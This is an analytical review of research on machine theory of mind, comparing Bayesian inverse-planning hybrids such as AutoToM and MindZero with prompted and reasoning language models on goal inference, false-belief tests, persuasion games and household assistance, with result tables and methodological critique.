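Without the entropy term, the model earns most by claiming to be certain. With it, the model earns most by reporting the correct posterior. This holds in general. If $w_i$ is the likelihood times the prior for hypothesis $i$, and $p_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$ is the posterior over the listed hypotheses, the reward can be rewritten as

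$$R = \log \sum_i w_i \;-\; \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The last sum is never negative, and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the posterior. The first term depends on which hypotheses the model lists, so training also favours lists that include good explanations. In variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior, this quantity is called the evidence lower bound.

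This works only if the hypotheses are distinct. A model that listed cupboard A twice, at 0.5 each, would score −0.13, higher than it could with an honest answer. The household prompt includes an instruction to give diverse goals, which should discourage such repetition.

Another loophole is to propose a goal that includes every object in the kitchen, which explains almost any action because it makes the person likely to pick up any particular object. In the household, the evaluator closes this loophole by giving such goals a low prior. It also gives a low prior to odd goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. In the gridworld, all goals have the same prior.

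### Where the likelihoods come from

In the gridworld, a planner supplies the action likelihoods during training, as in CLIPS. In the household, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B replaces the planner in the reward and estimates both the likelihoods and the priors, using prompts similar to AutoToM's. The household version of MindZero is closer to a compressed AutoToM than to a compressed CLIPS, because its small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, learn from the estimates of a 235-billion-parameter model.

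After training, MindZero no longer needs the evaluator. It generates its hypotheses and probabilities directly from the scene, so the Bayesian computation is done in training rather than at test time. For household assistance, however, Zhang, Lu and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to maintain the goals from step to step, as AutoToM does. They don't explain how they compute the weights in this step, so some explicit updating may remain at test time.

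MindZero runs much like a prompted model, but its skill comes from a training signal that uses essentially the same calculation as a hybrid model, so it fits neither approach exactly.

MindZero's training sets are small. For household assistance, it trained on 20 episodes totaling 968 steps. For MMToM-QA, it used 4,866 examples built from the benchmark's training videos, whereas BIP-ALM had used 20,000. But each setting needed its own training run, while AutoToM works on a new kind of question without any training. Each run used four H100 graphics processors, and the household evaluator used another four.

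### The household questions

MindZero's developers tested every method on all 600 MMToM-QA questions, using the same fused text. They also tested AutoToM and ThoughtTracing with several backend models, including new ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50. "Thinking" marks the reasoning version of a model.

| Model | Prompted | Prompted, with thinking | ThoughtTracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
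|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.8 | – | 43.5 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.8 | 45.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | – | 44.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.5 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 67.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | – | 72.3 | 80.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8 | – | – | – | – |

AutoToM improved on plain prompting by 11 to 17 points with all six backend models, and stronger models gained about as much as weaker ones. However, its lead on this benchmark was previously 39 points over GPT-4o and is now 11.5 over GPT-5.2. The lead shrank because prompted models improved while AutoToM's score fell, from 83.0% with GPT-4o in its developers' own test to 76.5% with GPT-5.2 in the MindZero study. The MindZero study used AutoToM's original prompts, and these may suit GPT-4o better.

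Thinking closes most of the remaining gap. It raised GPT-5.2's score by 8.5 points, to within 3 points of AutoToM with the same model. That difference is 18 questions out of 600, small enough to be due to chance. The table doesn't include AutoToM using GPT-5.2 with thinking, so it is still unknown whether AutoToM would add anything to that model.

Thinking did not help every model. Qwen3 235B used 33 times as much computation with thinking and scored half a point lower than without it. The Gemini 3 results don't show whether thinking helps, because the study compares Flash with Pro, which are different models. Pro did worse than Flash on these questions.

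MindZero reports accuracy gains of 1.7 to 2.5 times over the small models it started from, across both sets of questions. These multiples make the improvement look large because the untrained models scored below chance. The comparison with explicit hybrids is more informative. MindZero beat AutoToM by 18 to 27 points when both used the same small models. Some of AutoToM's weakness there came from formatting, since the small models sometimes produced output that it couldn't read, and the researchers then gave both options equal probability.

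The abstract goes further and describes MindZero as significantly more accurate than model-based methods. That is true when those methods use the same small model as MindZero, but AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.2% on the household questions, higher than every version of MindZero.

In the earlier scalable Bayesian planner study, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B supplied the likelihoods for explicit Bayesian inference, and the system scored 75.7%. MindZero used the same base model without the explicit calculation and scored 76.2%. The two studies average the questions differently, but their results show no sign that moving the inference from test time to training reduces accuracy.

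MindZero does save computation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues estimate the number of operations per answer as twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. With Qwen3 4B, MindZero needed 13 trillion operations per question, compared with 178 trillion for AutoToM and 291 trillion for ThoughtTracing. These figures leave out the computation used in training. There are no estimates for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3, whose makers don't publish the models' sizes.

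### A gridworld where distance matters

Construction is a 10-by-10 grid with up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of the objects side by side, so there are 28 possible goals. The person picks up the nearer object and carries it to the other one.

The researchers first asked 300 two-option questions. In one, the person intends to put something next to the yellow square, and the model has to judge from an image of the route whether the person is more likely to choose the orange square or the green one. ThoughtTracing and AutoToM can't read images, so they received coordinates and a map made of text characters.

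| Model | Prompted | Prompted, with thinking | ThoughtTracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 37.7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 43.3 | 44.7 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.3 | 44.3 | 53.0 | 44.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 57.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | – | 64.0 | 47.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | – | – | – | – |

GPT-5.2 was at chance with or without thinking. Gemini 3 Pro did far better, so a prompted model can answer many of these questions. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap between the two models comes from reading the image or from the inference.

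AutoToM did badly here, and with Gemini 3 Flash it scored 21 points lower than Flash alone. This is probably because its action likelihoods come from a language model rather than a planner. A language model can judge how likely someone who wants salmon is to open a fridge. But a step left on a grid is good evidence of a goal only if it shortens the route to one object more than to another, and judging that requires computing the routes. MindZero's training signal came from a planner that computes them, and its scores are correspondingly high.

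The 11-point gap between MindZero and Gemini 3 Pro also reflects a difference in training. MindZero had trained on 2,400 questions of the same kind, about the same sort of simulated person, while Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, had no examples to learn from.

### No help at all from the large models

In the assistance version, the model proposes two candidate goals with probabilities at each step, or ten in the household version, and a helping planner chooses an action that suits them. The large models ran with thinking turned off because a helper has to respond in real time, and the researchers left out AutoToM and ThoughtTracing because they were too slow. The figures are speedups in percent. The gridworld results use the Qwen versions that accept images.

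| | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| MindZero, Qwen3 4B | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| MindZero, Qwen3-VL 8B | 24.5 | – |
| MindZero, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 17.4 |
| MindZero, Llama 3.2 3B | – | 4.3 |

In the gridworld, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were exactly as useful as a helper that stood still. Their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and had picked nothing up by the time the task ended. MindZero's guesses became steadily more accurate as the person moved, while the other models' accuracy stayed low until near the end, when there was little left to help with.

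Gemini 3 Flash scored zero here because its guesses were too unstable for this helper to use. It still learned something from the person's moves, since it answered 68% of the gridworld questions correctly. A helper that averaged the guesses over several steps might have benefited from them.

The prompts differed too. MindZero's prompt included the rule that the person always goes to the nearer object first, and required the model to list each goal's two objects in that order. The large models' prompts had no such rule. Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives MindZero a stronger hint about the layout. Knowing which object comes first helps the model interpret the person's route and decide which object the helper should fetch. It is impossible to tell how much of the 24.5% depends on the hint without testing GPT-5.2 or Gemini with the same hint. The test was also small, with 20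 episodes, each run with three random seeds.

### A closer contest in the household

The household results are much closer. MindZero with Qwen3 4B led Gemini 3 Flash by 1.4 points over 16 episodes, each run three times. The lead is too small, and the episodes too few, to show which is better. MindZero clearly outperformed its own untrained model and had about twice GPT-5.2's speedup. It also helped more than Qwen3 235B, the model that had supplied its rewards, while using less than a fifth of the computation.

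Zhang, Lu and colleagues describe the training and test apartments as different, but their appendix lists one of the two test apartments among the five used for training. The result therefore only partly reflects performance in unfamiliar homes.

Question-answering scores poorly predicted which model would help most. Llama 3.2 3B was the best version of MindZero on MMToM-QA but the worst in the household, with a speedup of 4.3%. It could not write goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on goals written by the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that it learned that model's poor guesses along with the format. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were 2 points apart on the questions, yet Gemini helped nearly twice as much.

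Prompted models have improved at this task since the AutoToM test. GPT-4o scored the same as random guessing in that test, but GPT-5.2 now scores about 12 points above it and Gemini 3 Flash about 20. MindZero is 21 points above random guessing, as AutoToM was in its own test. The two tests used different episodes, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that MindZero helps more than AutoToM, the slower hybrid it was meant to replace.

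A direct comparison was possible, because speedup is measured in steps rather than seconds and the AutoToM researchers had already run their system on this benchmark. Leaving out slow methods excludes AutoToM with a new backend model and GPT-5.2 with thinking, the two most interesting systems for testing whether explicit inverse planning still improves on a strong prompted model. The exclusion does make sense for someone choosing a helper to install today.

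### One hypothesis or ten

The researchers removed parts of MindZero and retrained it, using Qwen3 4B in the household.

| Version | Speedup (%) |
|---|---|
| Full MindZero | 19.1 |
| No prior | 17.0 |
| One hypothesis | 10.3 |
| No entropy term | 5.2 |

With a single hypothesis, the speedup fell by nearly half. This is better evidence for the value of tracking several hypotheses than the ThoughtTracing study provides, because ThoughtTracing always used four hypotheses. But the ablation measures two effects together. Extra hypotheses may improve the inference by keeping an unlikely goal available until the evidence favours it. They also let the planner choose actions that are useful under several goals, as CLIPS did when it unlocked the door that led to both gems.

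Removing the entropy term hurt performance even more, although the model could still list ten hypotheses. As the cupboard figures show, training without that term rewards a model for putting all its probability on the hypothesis it rates most likely, which leaves the rest of the list of little use to a planner. It is less clear why this would be worse than having one hypothesis. With 16 test episodes, the order of the last two rows could be due to chance, but both are far below the full version.

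### Twelve people

Real people may not follow a planner as the simulated person does. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore had 12 students at Johns Hopkins University do four of the household tasks through a computer interface, either alone or with one of three helpers. The helpers differed only in the model that inferred the goal.

| Task | Steps alone | Speedup with untrained Qwen3 4B (%) | With MindZero (%) | With Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
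|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 23.7 | 37.5 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 47 | −18.5 | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 47 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 7.6 |
| 13 | 114 | −3.9 | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Average | – | 2.6 | 19.7 | 23.4 |

MindZero's average is almost the same as its average with simulated people (19.1%), so what it learned from a planner's behaviour carried over to these students. It also beat the untrained version of the same model on all four tasks, and the untrained version slowed people down on two of them.

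Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than MindZero on average and on three of the four tasks. The researchers report that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24) and describe the two as comparable, but the study is too small to establish that. A one-sided test on the four published task averages reproduces p = 0.24, while the usual two-sided test gives about 0.49. With only four pairs of averages and this much variation between them, the gap would have had to reach about 15 points to be significant, so Gemini could be considerably better, or somewhat worse, without the test detecting it.

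A household helper built on a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to run locally, cut the number of steps by a useful amount for real people. The model first needed training for that household task, and Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well in this sample without such training. The comparison did not include AutoToM or any model with thinking turned on.

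## What reasoning models do on these tests without a hybrid

In the MindZero study, turning on thinking raised GPT-5.2's score on MMToM-QA by 8.5 points but did not improve Qwen3 235B's. If long reasoning could reliably replace inverse planning, nobody would need to build a hybrid. Inverse planning includes tracking what a person has seen, predicting what they would do given a particular goal or belief, and working back from their actions to the best explanation. Reasoning training seems to help much more with some of these parts than with others.

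### The same models with and without reasoning

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Hi-ToM, which AutoToM's developers also used, tests beliefs nested up to four deep. ToMATO covers what the speakers in a conversation believe, want, intend, feel or know, and what they think about each other's minds. ToMBench covers a similarly broad range of mental states but without nesting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and then with reasoning.

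| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 32B, reasoning mode | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

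The Qwen3 rows are the cleanest comparison because the same weights run with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised scores for every pair on ToMBench and lowered them for every pair on ToMATO, by about 3 points on average in each case. On Hi-ToM, the changes range from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 14.5 and average close to zero.

The non-reasoning scores probably include some reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen3 32B's Hi-ToM score from 52.5% to 64.7% and DeepSeek-V3's from 66.5% to 72.3%. Each model's score in the table is exactly halfway between its two figures, so the table appears to average the two kinds of prompt. Reasoning mode raised Qwen3 32B's score by more than 15 points compared with plain prompting. DeepSeek-R1 still scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 did with either prompt.

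On ToMBench, reasoning helped most with questions about beliefs, by an average of 6 points over the five pairs. For desires and intentions the average gain was about zero. (Gong and colleagues describe intention as a strength of the reasoning models, but two of the five did worse on it than their counterparts.)

o3 had the best Hi-ToM score in the study, 83.8%, at its lowest effort setting. AutoToM scored 72.5% in its developers' test. The comparison is rough because the developers used a subset of 200 questions and their GPT-4o score was 11 points lower than the study's. But it gives no reason to think that a strong reasoning model needs a hybrid to track nested beliefs.

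### Why more reasoning sometimes hurt

o3's Hi-ToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3% at its highest effort setting. The effort setting made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. Open models also did better on Hi-ToM when they reasoned less. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They also tried stopping a model once it had used the word "wait" too often, since that word usually opens another round of checking. This raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 57.1% to 70.1%, but Qwen3 32B gained only 0.2 points.

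The researchers argue that the decline occurs because a model has little to check when it guesses about someone's mind, whereas in mathematics it can check its intermediate steps. A longer chain of reasoning then adds noise and may replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

I would expect that account to predict the most trouble on the most ambiguous questions, and the results go the other way.

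Each answer on Hi-ToM follows from who was in the room when an object moved, and a person could check every step. Yet Hi-ToM is the only one of the three benchmarks on which extra reasoning effort clearly hurt performance.

The limit on response length may be part of the explanation. Gong and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster around that length, so some may have been cut off before the model reached an answer. If so, forcing a model to answer early would raise its score for a reason unrelated to theory of mind.

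The cap probably doesn't fully explain the result. AutoToM reports almost the same Hi-ToM score for DeepSeek-R1 (56.5%), with the same collapse on beliefs nested four deep. Unless that test used a similar cap, the model's reasoning fails at that depth even without one. But o3-mini at high effort answered 77.5% of those questions correctly in the same test, so long reasoning doesn't have to fail there.

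### With and without the answer options

Hi-ToM questions come with a long list of containers to choose from, 15 in one published example. Gong and colleagues removed the list and asked the models to name the container. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% in reasoning mode. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's score fell by about 5 points.

After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers concluded that the list encourages a shortcut. Instead of working through the story, a model goes through the options and looks for one it can justify. Without the list, the same model followed the events in order. (If this also made its reasoning shorter, fewer responses would have hit the cap.)

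In a further test, models reasoned without seeing the answer options, which were shown only when they had to answer. This improved scores on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many questions are open-ended. For example, one ToMBench question asks why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang. A model that hasn't seen the options may conclude that the two are agreeing to go to the park, which isn't one of the options.

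In multiple-choice questions, the answer options supply the hypotheses for reasoning models, as they do for BIP-ALM and AutoToM. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how well either kind of system would do without the options.

### Altered false-belief stories

In 2023, Tomer Ullman reported that a GPT-3 model could pass standard false-belief stories but failed when he changed a detail, for example by making a container transparent. His paper, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, became a standard reference for the argument that such models match patterns without understanding the principle behind the stories.

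Newer models may have seen Ullman's stories in training, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* uses new stories built on the same principles. In several, a shoe box labeled "nike shoes" holds toys. In one version the cardboard is see-through. In another, Jake believes a friend who has told him to ignore the label, and in a third, Jake packed the toys and wrote the label himself. Other stories follow the Sally–Anne plot. Adu puts a flower somewhere and goes to school, and Lin moves it. In one version, Lin first phones Adu to tell him.

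The researchers tested four reasoning models and also ran Anthropic's Claude with its thinking turned off. They graded both the answer and the explanation, and gave half credit for a near miss. The table separates four questions in which the flower is in plain view, because nearly every model failed them.

| | Other alterations (out of 10) | Flower in plain view (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking | 10 | 0 |
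| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, no thinking | 7 | 0 |

With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake would expect shoes in the box he had just filled with toys, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. They take this as a sign that the model already had the ability but didn't use it reliably. They think reasoning training makes a model more likely to find a solution it could already reach, and doesn't give it a new form of theory of mind.

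That fits the Jake example, but the researchers' experiment can't establish it. Claude with thinking off has still had reasoning training, so it isn't the same as the model before that training. The researchers suggest a better test would be to sample many answers from a base model and check whether any of them is right.

In the plain-view stories, the flower is moved from a transparent bag to an aquarium, or from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The intended answer is that Adu will see it in its new place as soon as he walks in. The researchers suggest the models fail because they can't picture the room. But the stories also state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question is where he will look for the flower. That wording points to the usual false-belief answer, which a careful reader might also give. The failures also resemble a bias found in the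 ThoughtTracing study, where o1 and o3-mini tended to treat characters as mistaken even when those characters had watched an object being moved.

These findings conflict less with those of Gong and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, scoring 9 out of 10 on the altered stories but only 54.9% on Hi-ToM. The altered stories test whether a misleading detail can disrupt an easy inference, while Hi-ToM tests whether a model can complete a long one. Reasoning could easily help a model identify the misleading detail without enabling it to track four nested beliefs. The evidence for greater robustness is thin, though, because the only comparison of one model with and without thinking found a difference of three points out of ten.

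### Better on beliefs than on goals

Neither set of questions measures how well a model infers a goal from a series of actions, which is where hybrids had their largest advantage. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* also reprints relevant scores from the ThoughtTracing study, for the text-only version of MMToM-QA with letters replacing the names of objects and places. Guessing would score 50%.

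| | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| o1, medium effort | 94.1 | 60.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.5 | 24.5 |

As in the AutoToM study, o3-mini did well on beliefs but scored below chance on goals. o1 did better on goals, at 60.2%, but the percentages imply a sample of only about 98 goal questions, so that score is barely distinguishable from guessing. More reasoning effort made little difference, as o1 scored 57.1% at the low setting and 59.2% at the high one.

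### Does one model of the mind run both ways?

Inverse planning uses a single model both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were consistent with each other.

In the researchers' first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. For each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

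GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that accounts for beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. This test is fairly easy, because the nearby box is the rational choice in 85% of cases. But GPT-4o sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room, so it wasn't just choosing the box every time.

The second setting has the same logical structure, with film genres in place of fruit. Someone at a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. If GPT-4o used one general model of how people act, its answers in one setting should predict its answers in the other. The correlation between settings was only 0.48 for predicted actions. For mental states inferred from actions, it was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

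Some of this mismatch may be reasonable. A person might walk 50 steps for oranges but refuse to wait another 85 minutes for a romance, so the probabilities can differ even though the structure is the same. The researchers chose not to use human answers as a standard, so it is unclear how strongly a sensible person's answers would correlate.

The last test avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within one setting. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. A model predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 0.80 if he dislikes apples, 0.10 if he likes both fruits, and 0.05 if he dislikes oranges (these numbers are invented). If he then walks to the basket, and the three preferences were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 that he dislikes apples. If the model gives 0.40 when asked for this probability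 directly, its answer is inconsistent with its predictions.

Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions in this way, and the results didn't match its direct inferences well in either setting. They also tried a more lenient check, in which they fed each inferred belief or desire back to GPT-4o and asked whether it would now predict the action it had just explained. It failed often enough that they rejected the idea of a consistent model. They also call the predictions and inferences unrelated, which is a stronger claim than rejecting a consistent model requires.

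This helps explain why LIMP and AutoToM outperformed GPT-4o, their backend model. Both calculate their inferences from GPT-4o's forward predictions, so the inferences have to agree with those predictions.

The study covers only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. The researchers expect other language models to behave similarly, but a reasoning model could in principle run the forward predictions in its own chain of thought.

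### When the model has to ask

In all the tests above, the model only observes. An assistant can also ask questions, and sometimes has to. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game that a player can win consistently only by finding out what someone else knows and wants.

The player has to persuade a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target knows only some of these effects, and the player can reveal others but can't lie. In one game, the target likes safety and fast development and initially prefers proposal C, while the player wants proposal A. The player can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the player also reveals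 the benefits of B, the target will prefer B and the player will lose.

The target is a program that always chooses the best proposal given the information it has. It truthfully answers questions about that information and its preferences, but reveals nothing unless asked. The player can see both from the start in the revealed condition but has to ask about them in the hidden condition.

The researchers recruited 124 people and ran about 200 games per condition. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 and compared its results with those from the same human games. The table shows the percentage of games won. A player who revealed facts at random would win at most about 7.5% of games.

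| | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 22 |
| o1-preview | 18 | 78 |
| o3 | 6 | 65 |

People beat o1-preview by 11 percentage points in the hidden condition (p = 0.006). That gap puts o1-preview's win rate at 18%, but the 2025 paper also reports that the model gained 68 points when the information was revealed, which would put it at 10%. The newer o3 did no better than chance in the hidden condition. In the revealed condition, both models won far more often than people did.

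When the models were told the target's mental state, DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% of the games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. When that state was hidden, all the models did about equally badly. Reasoning training therefore helped models work out which facts would change the target's mind once they knew its mental state, but it didn't help them discover that state.

The models did poorly mainly because they didn't ask enough. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, compared with at most 23% for any model. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, while people revealed 0.5. o3 did ask questions, 4.7 per game on average, but it also revealed 5.3 facts, about twice as many as people did, and revealing too much loses the game.

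Moore and colleagues suggest that the models lack a causal understanding of other minds, but their variants of the game suggest a narrower problem. o1-preview could use answers well, but mostly failed to ask for them when it needed them. When each turn was an explicit choice between asking and revealing, it won 80% of hidden games, the same share as with the information revealed. An example of a well-played game raised its score to 60%, but a hint about asking questions didn't help. Each variant had only 20 games. Non-reasoning models also asked more questions in these variants, but didn't win more often.

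The human scores should also be read with some caution, because people did no better when they could see the target's mind. This suggests that many found the game confusing or ignored the extra information. Some never won. In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failures could reflect limits in planning or memory, or a poor fit with such an uncooperative target.

When the targets were human, the ranking changed. o3 persuaded them more successfully than human players did, both when the targets played assigned roles and when they acted on their own views, though its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. People volunteer information and respond to rhetoric, so a persuader can succeed without working out what they think. The result is therefore mixed for assistants, since a model that persuades people may not understand what they want.

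None of this shows that a hybrid would do better, since neither study tested one, and CLIPS can't ask questions either.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a game that also requires action but allows no questions. Two players each have a profession and see the same four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating.

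In an invented example, one player is a chef, the other is a sailor, and the words are "knife", "anchor", "galley" and "house". If both know each other's profession, the best choice is "galley", which suits both. If only the chef knows, the chef should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of kitchens. If neither knows, the researchers count "house" as the right choice, since it doesn't depend on either profession.

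Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, made it in only 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other. The usual mistake was that the better-informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

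This suggests that a 2026 reasoning model can act on what another player doesn't know, at least when the prompt states who knows what. MindGames was harder because the player had to discover that information. The result may also overstate Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability, because the model generated the game's professions and word lists and so was playing with its own associations.

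## Whether the comparisons were fair, and what they measure

The hybrids often had an advantage like Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the word game, because their developers wrote the problems or picked the benchmarks, and also decided how to prompt the competing language models. The same few people also worked on many of these systems. Joshua Tenenbaum or Tianmin Shu co-wrote the papers on CLIPS, BIP-ALM, LIMP, AutoToM, ThoughtTracing and MindZero, and the two people who led the LaBToM paper also led the work on CLIPS.

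This overlap probably means that the older hybrids were set up carefully. For example, AutoToM's first author ran the AutoToM experiments in the MindZero study, so poor set-up is an unlikely reason for its lower scores there. The prompted models were not run by anyone with a similar stake in their performance, and prompts can make a large difference. Worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 50% to 85% on Saad and colleagues' version of the CLIPS puzzles.

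### What each side had to work with

The first table lists each system's information and training. The second lists the language models, the calls made to them and the source of the behaviour.

| System | Written by hand for the task | The system's input | The prompted models' input | Training or fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | Rules, goals, action costs, actions worth mentioning | Exact map and every move | One picture, the instruction and the rules | 18 sample wordings in the prompt |
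| BIP-ALM | Symbols and variables for one person searching a home | Simulator's records and text | Eight video frames and text | 20,000 examples |
| LIMP | Three mental variables | Video and text, turned into fused text | Video and text | None |
| LaBToM | Rules, possible beliefs, meanings of words such as "might" | Exact map and every move | Image or video, in some prompts with a written account | Thresholds and $\beta$ fitted to people's ratings |
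| AutoToM | A menu of mental variables | Story or fused text | The same | None |
| ThoughtTracing | A fixed procedure | Text | The same | None |
| MindZero | A reward for each setting, with a planner in the gridworld | Fused text or an image | The same, but without the nearest-object rule in gridworld assistance | 4,866 examples for MMToM-QA, 2,400 gridworld questions, 1,000 gridworld episodes, 20 household episodes |

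| System | Its language model | Prompted models | Language model calls per answer | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | curie or davinci-002 | GPT-4V | One batch that scores every command | Researchers, then a planner |
| BIP-ALM | GPT-J or LLaMA 2, with GPT-4 to read the text | GPT-4V, GPT-4 | A score for each action under each hypothesis | A planner; three people in an extra test |
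| LIMP | GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro for the video | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Several to prepare the text, then a score for each action under each hypothesis | A computer program |
| LaBToM | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | A translation of the sentence | Researchers |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, reasoning models | 27 on average | Templates and programs, including MMToM-QA's planner |
| ThoughtTracing | Four models | The same four, reasoning models | Several at every step | Benchmark stories and conversations, and MMToM-QA's planner |
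| MindZero | Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | The same models untrained, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 | One | Planners; 12 people in an extra test |

A list of possible goals gives a model much less of an advantage than an exact map or a hint like MindZero's rule about the nearest object. GPT-4V's prompt named the same four gems that CLIPS considered, and in a multiple-choice benchmark both kinds of model get the hypotheses from the answer options.

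The literal listeners compared with CLIPS were also at a disadvantage. Once a literal listener had carried out the instruction, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let only the person move in the gridworld, whereas CLIPS's assistant went on helping. A literal-minded assistant might well stop there, but some of the extra steps in its plans then come from stopping after one instruction rather than from misunderstanding it.

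Only AutoToM and ThoughtTracing were compared with a prompted baseline that used the same language model and received the same text. On the household tasks, MindZero and its untrained version share the same input and starting model but differ in training. For LIMP, the ablation that removes inverse planning is a fairer comparison than the main one.

LIMP's published lead over GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM was 26 points. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the fused text, it scored 63.6% instead of 50.6%, which cuts the lead to 13 points. Half of LIMP's advantage may therefore come from how it prepares the scene, before it does any inverse planning. But the two studies must also differ in some other way, because GPT-4o scored only 53.2% when Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions.

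### Twenty-seven calls against one

Even when both methods get the same text and use the same language model, AutoToM uses more computation. It calls GPT-4o 27 times per question on average, while the prompted GPT-4o answers once. The number of calls varies by benchmark. In the first version of the paper, AutoToM made about 14 calls per BigToM question and 31 per MMToM-QA question.

An obvious control would be to ask GPT-4o the question 27 times and take the majority answer. The AutoToM, CLIPS and MindZero results do not include this baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran GPT-4V without worked examples because of cost and rate limits. At temperature 0, repeating the question would have produced nearly the same answer each time anyway.

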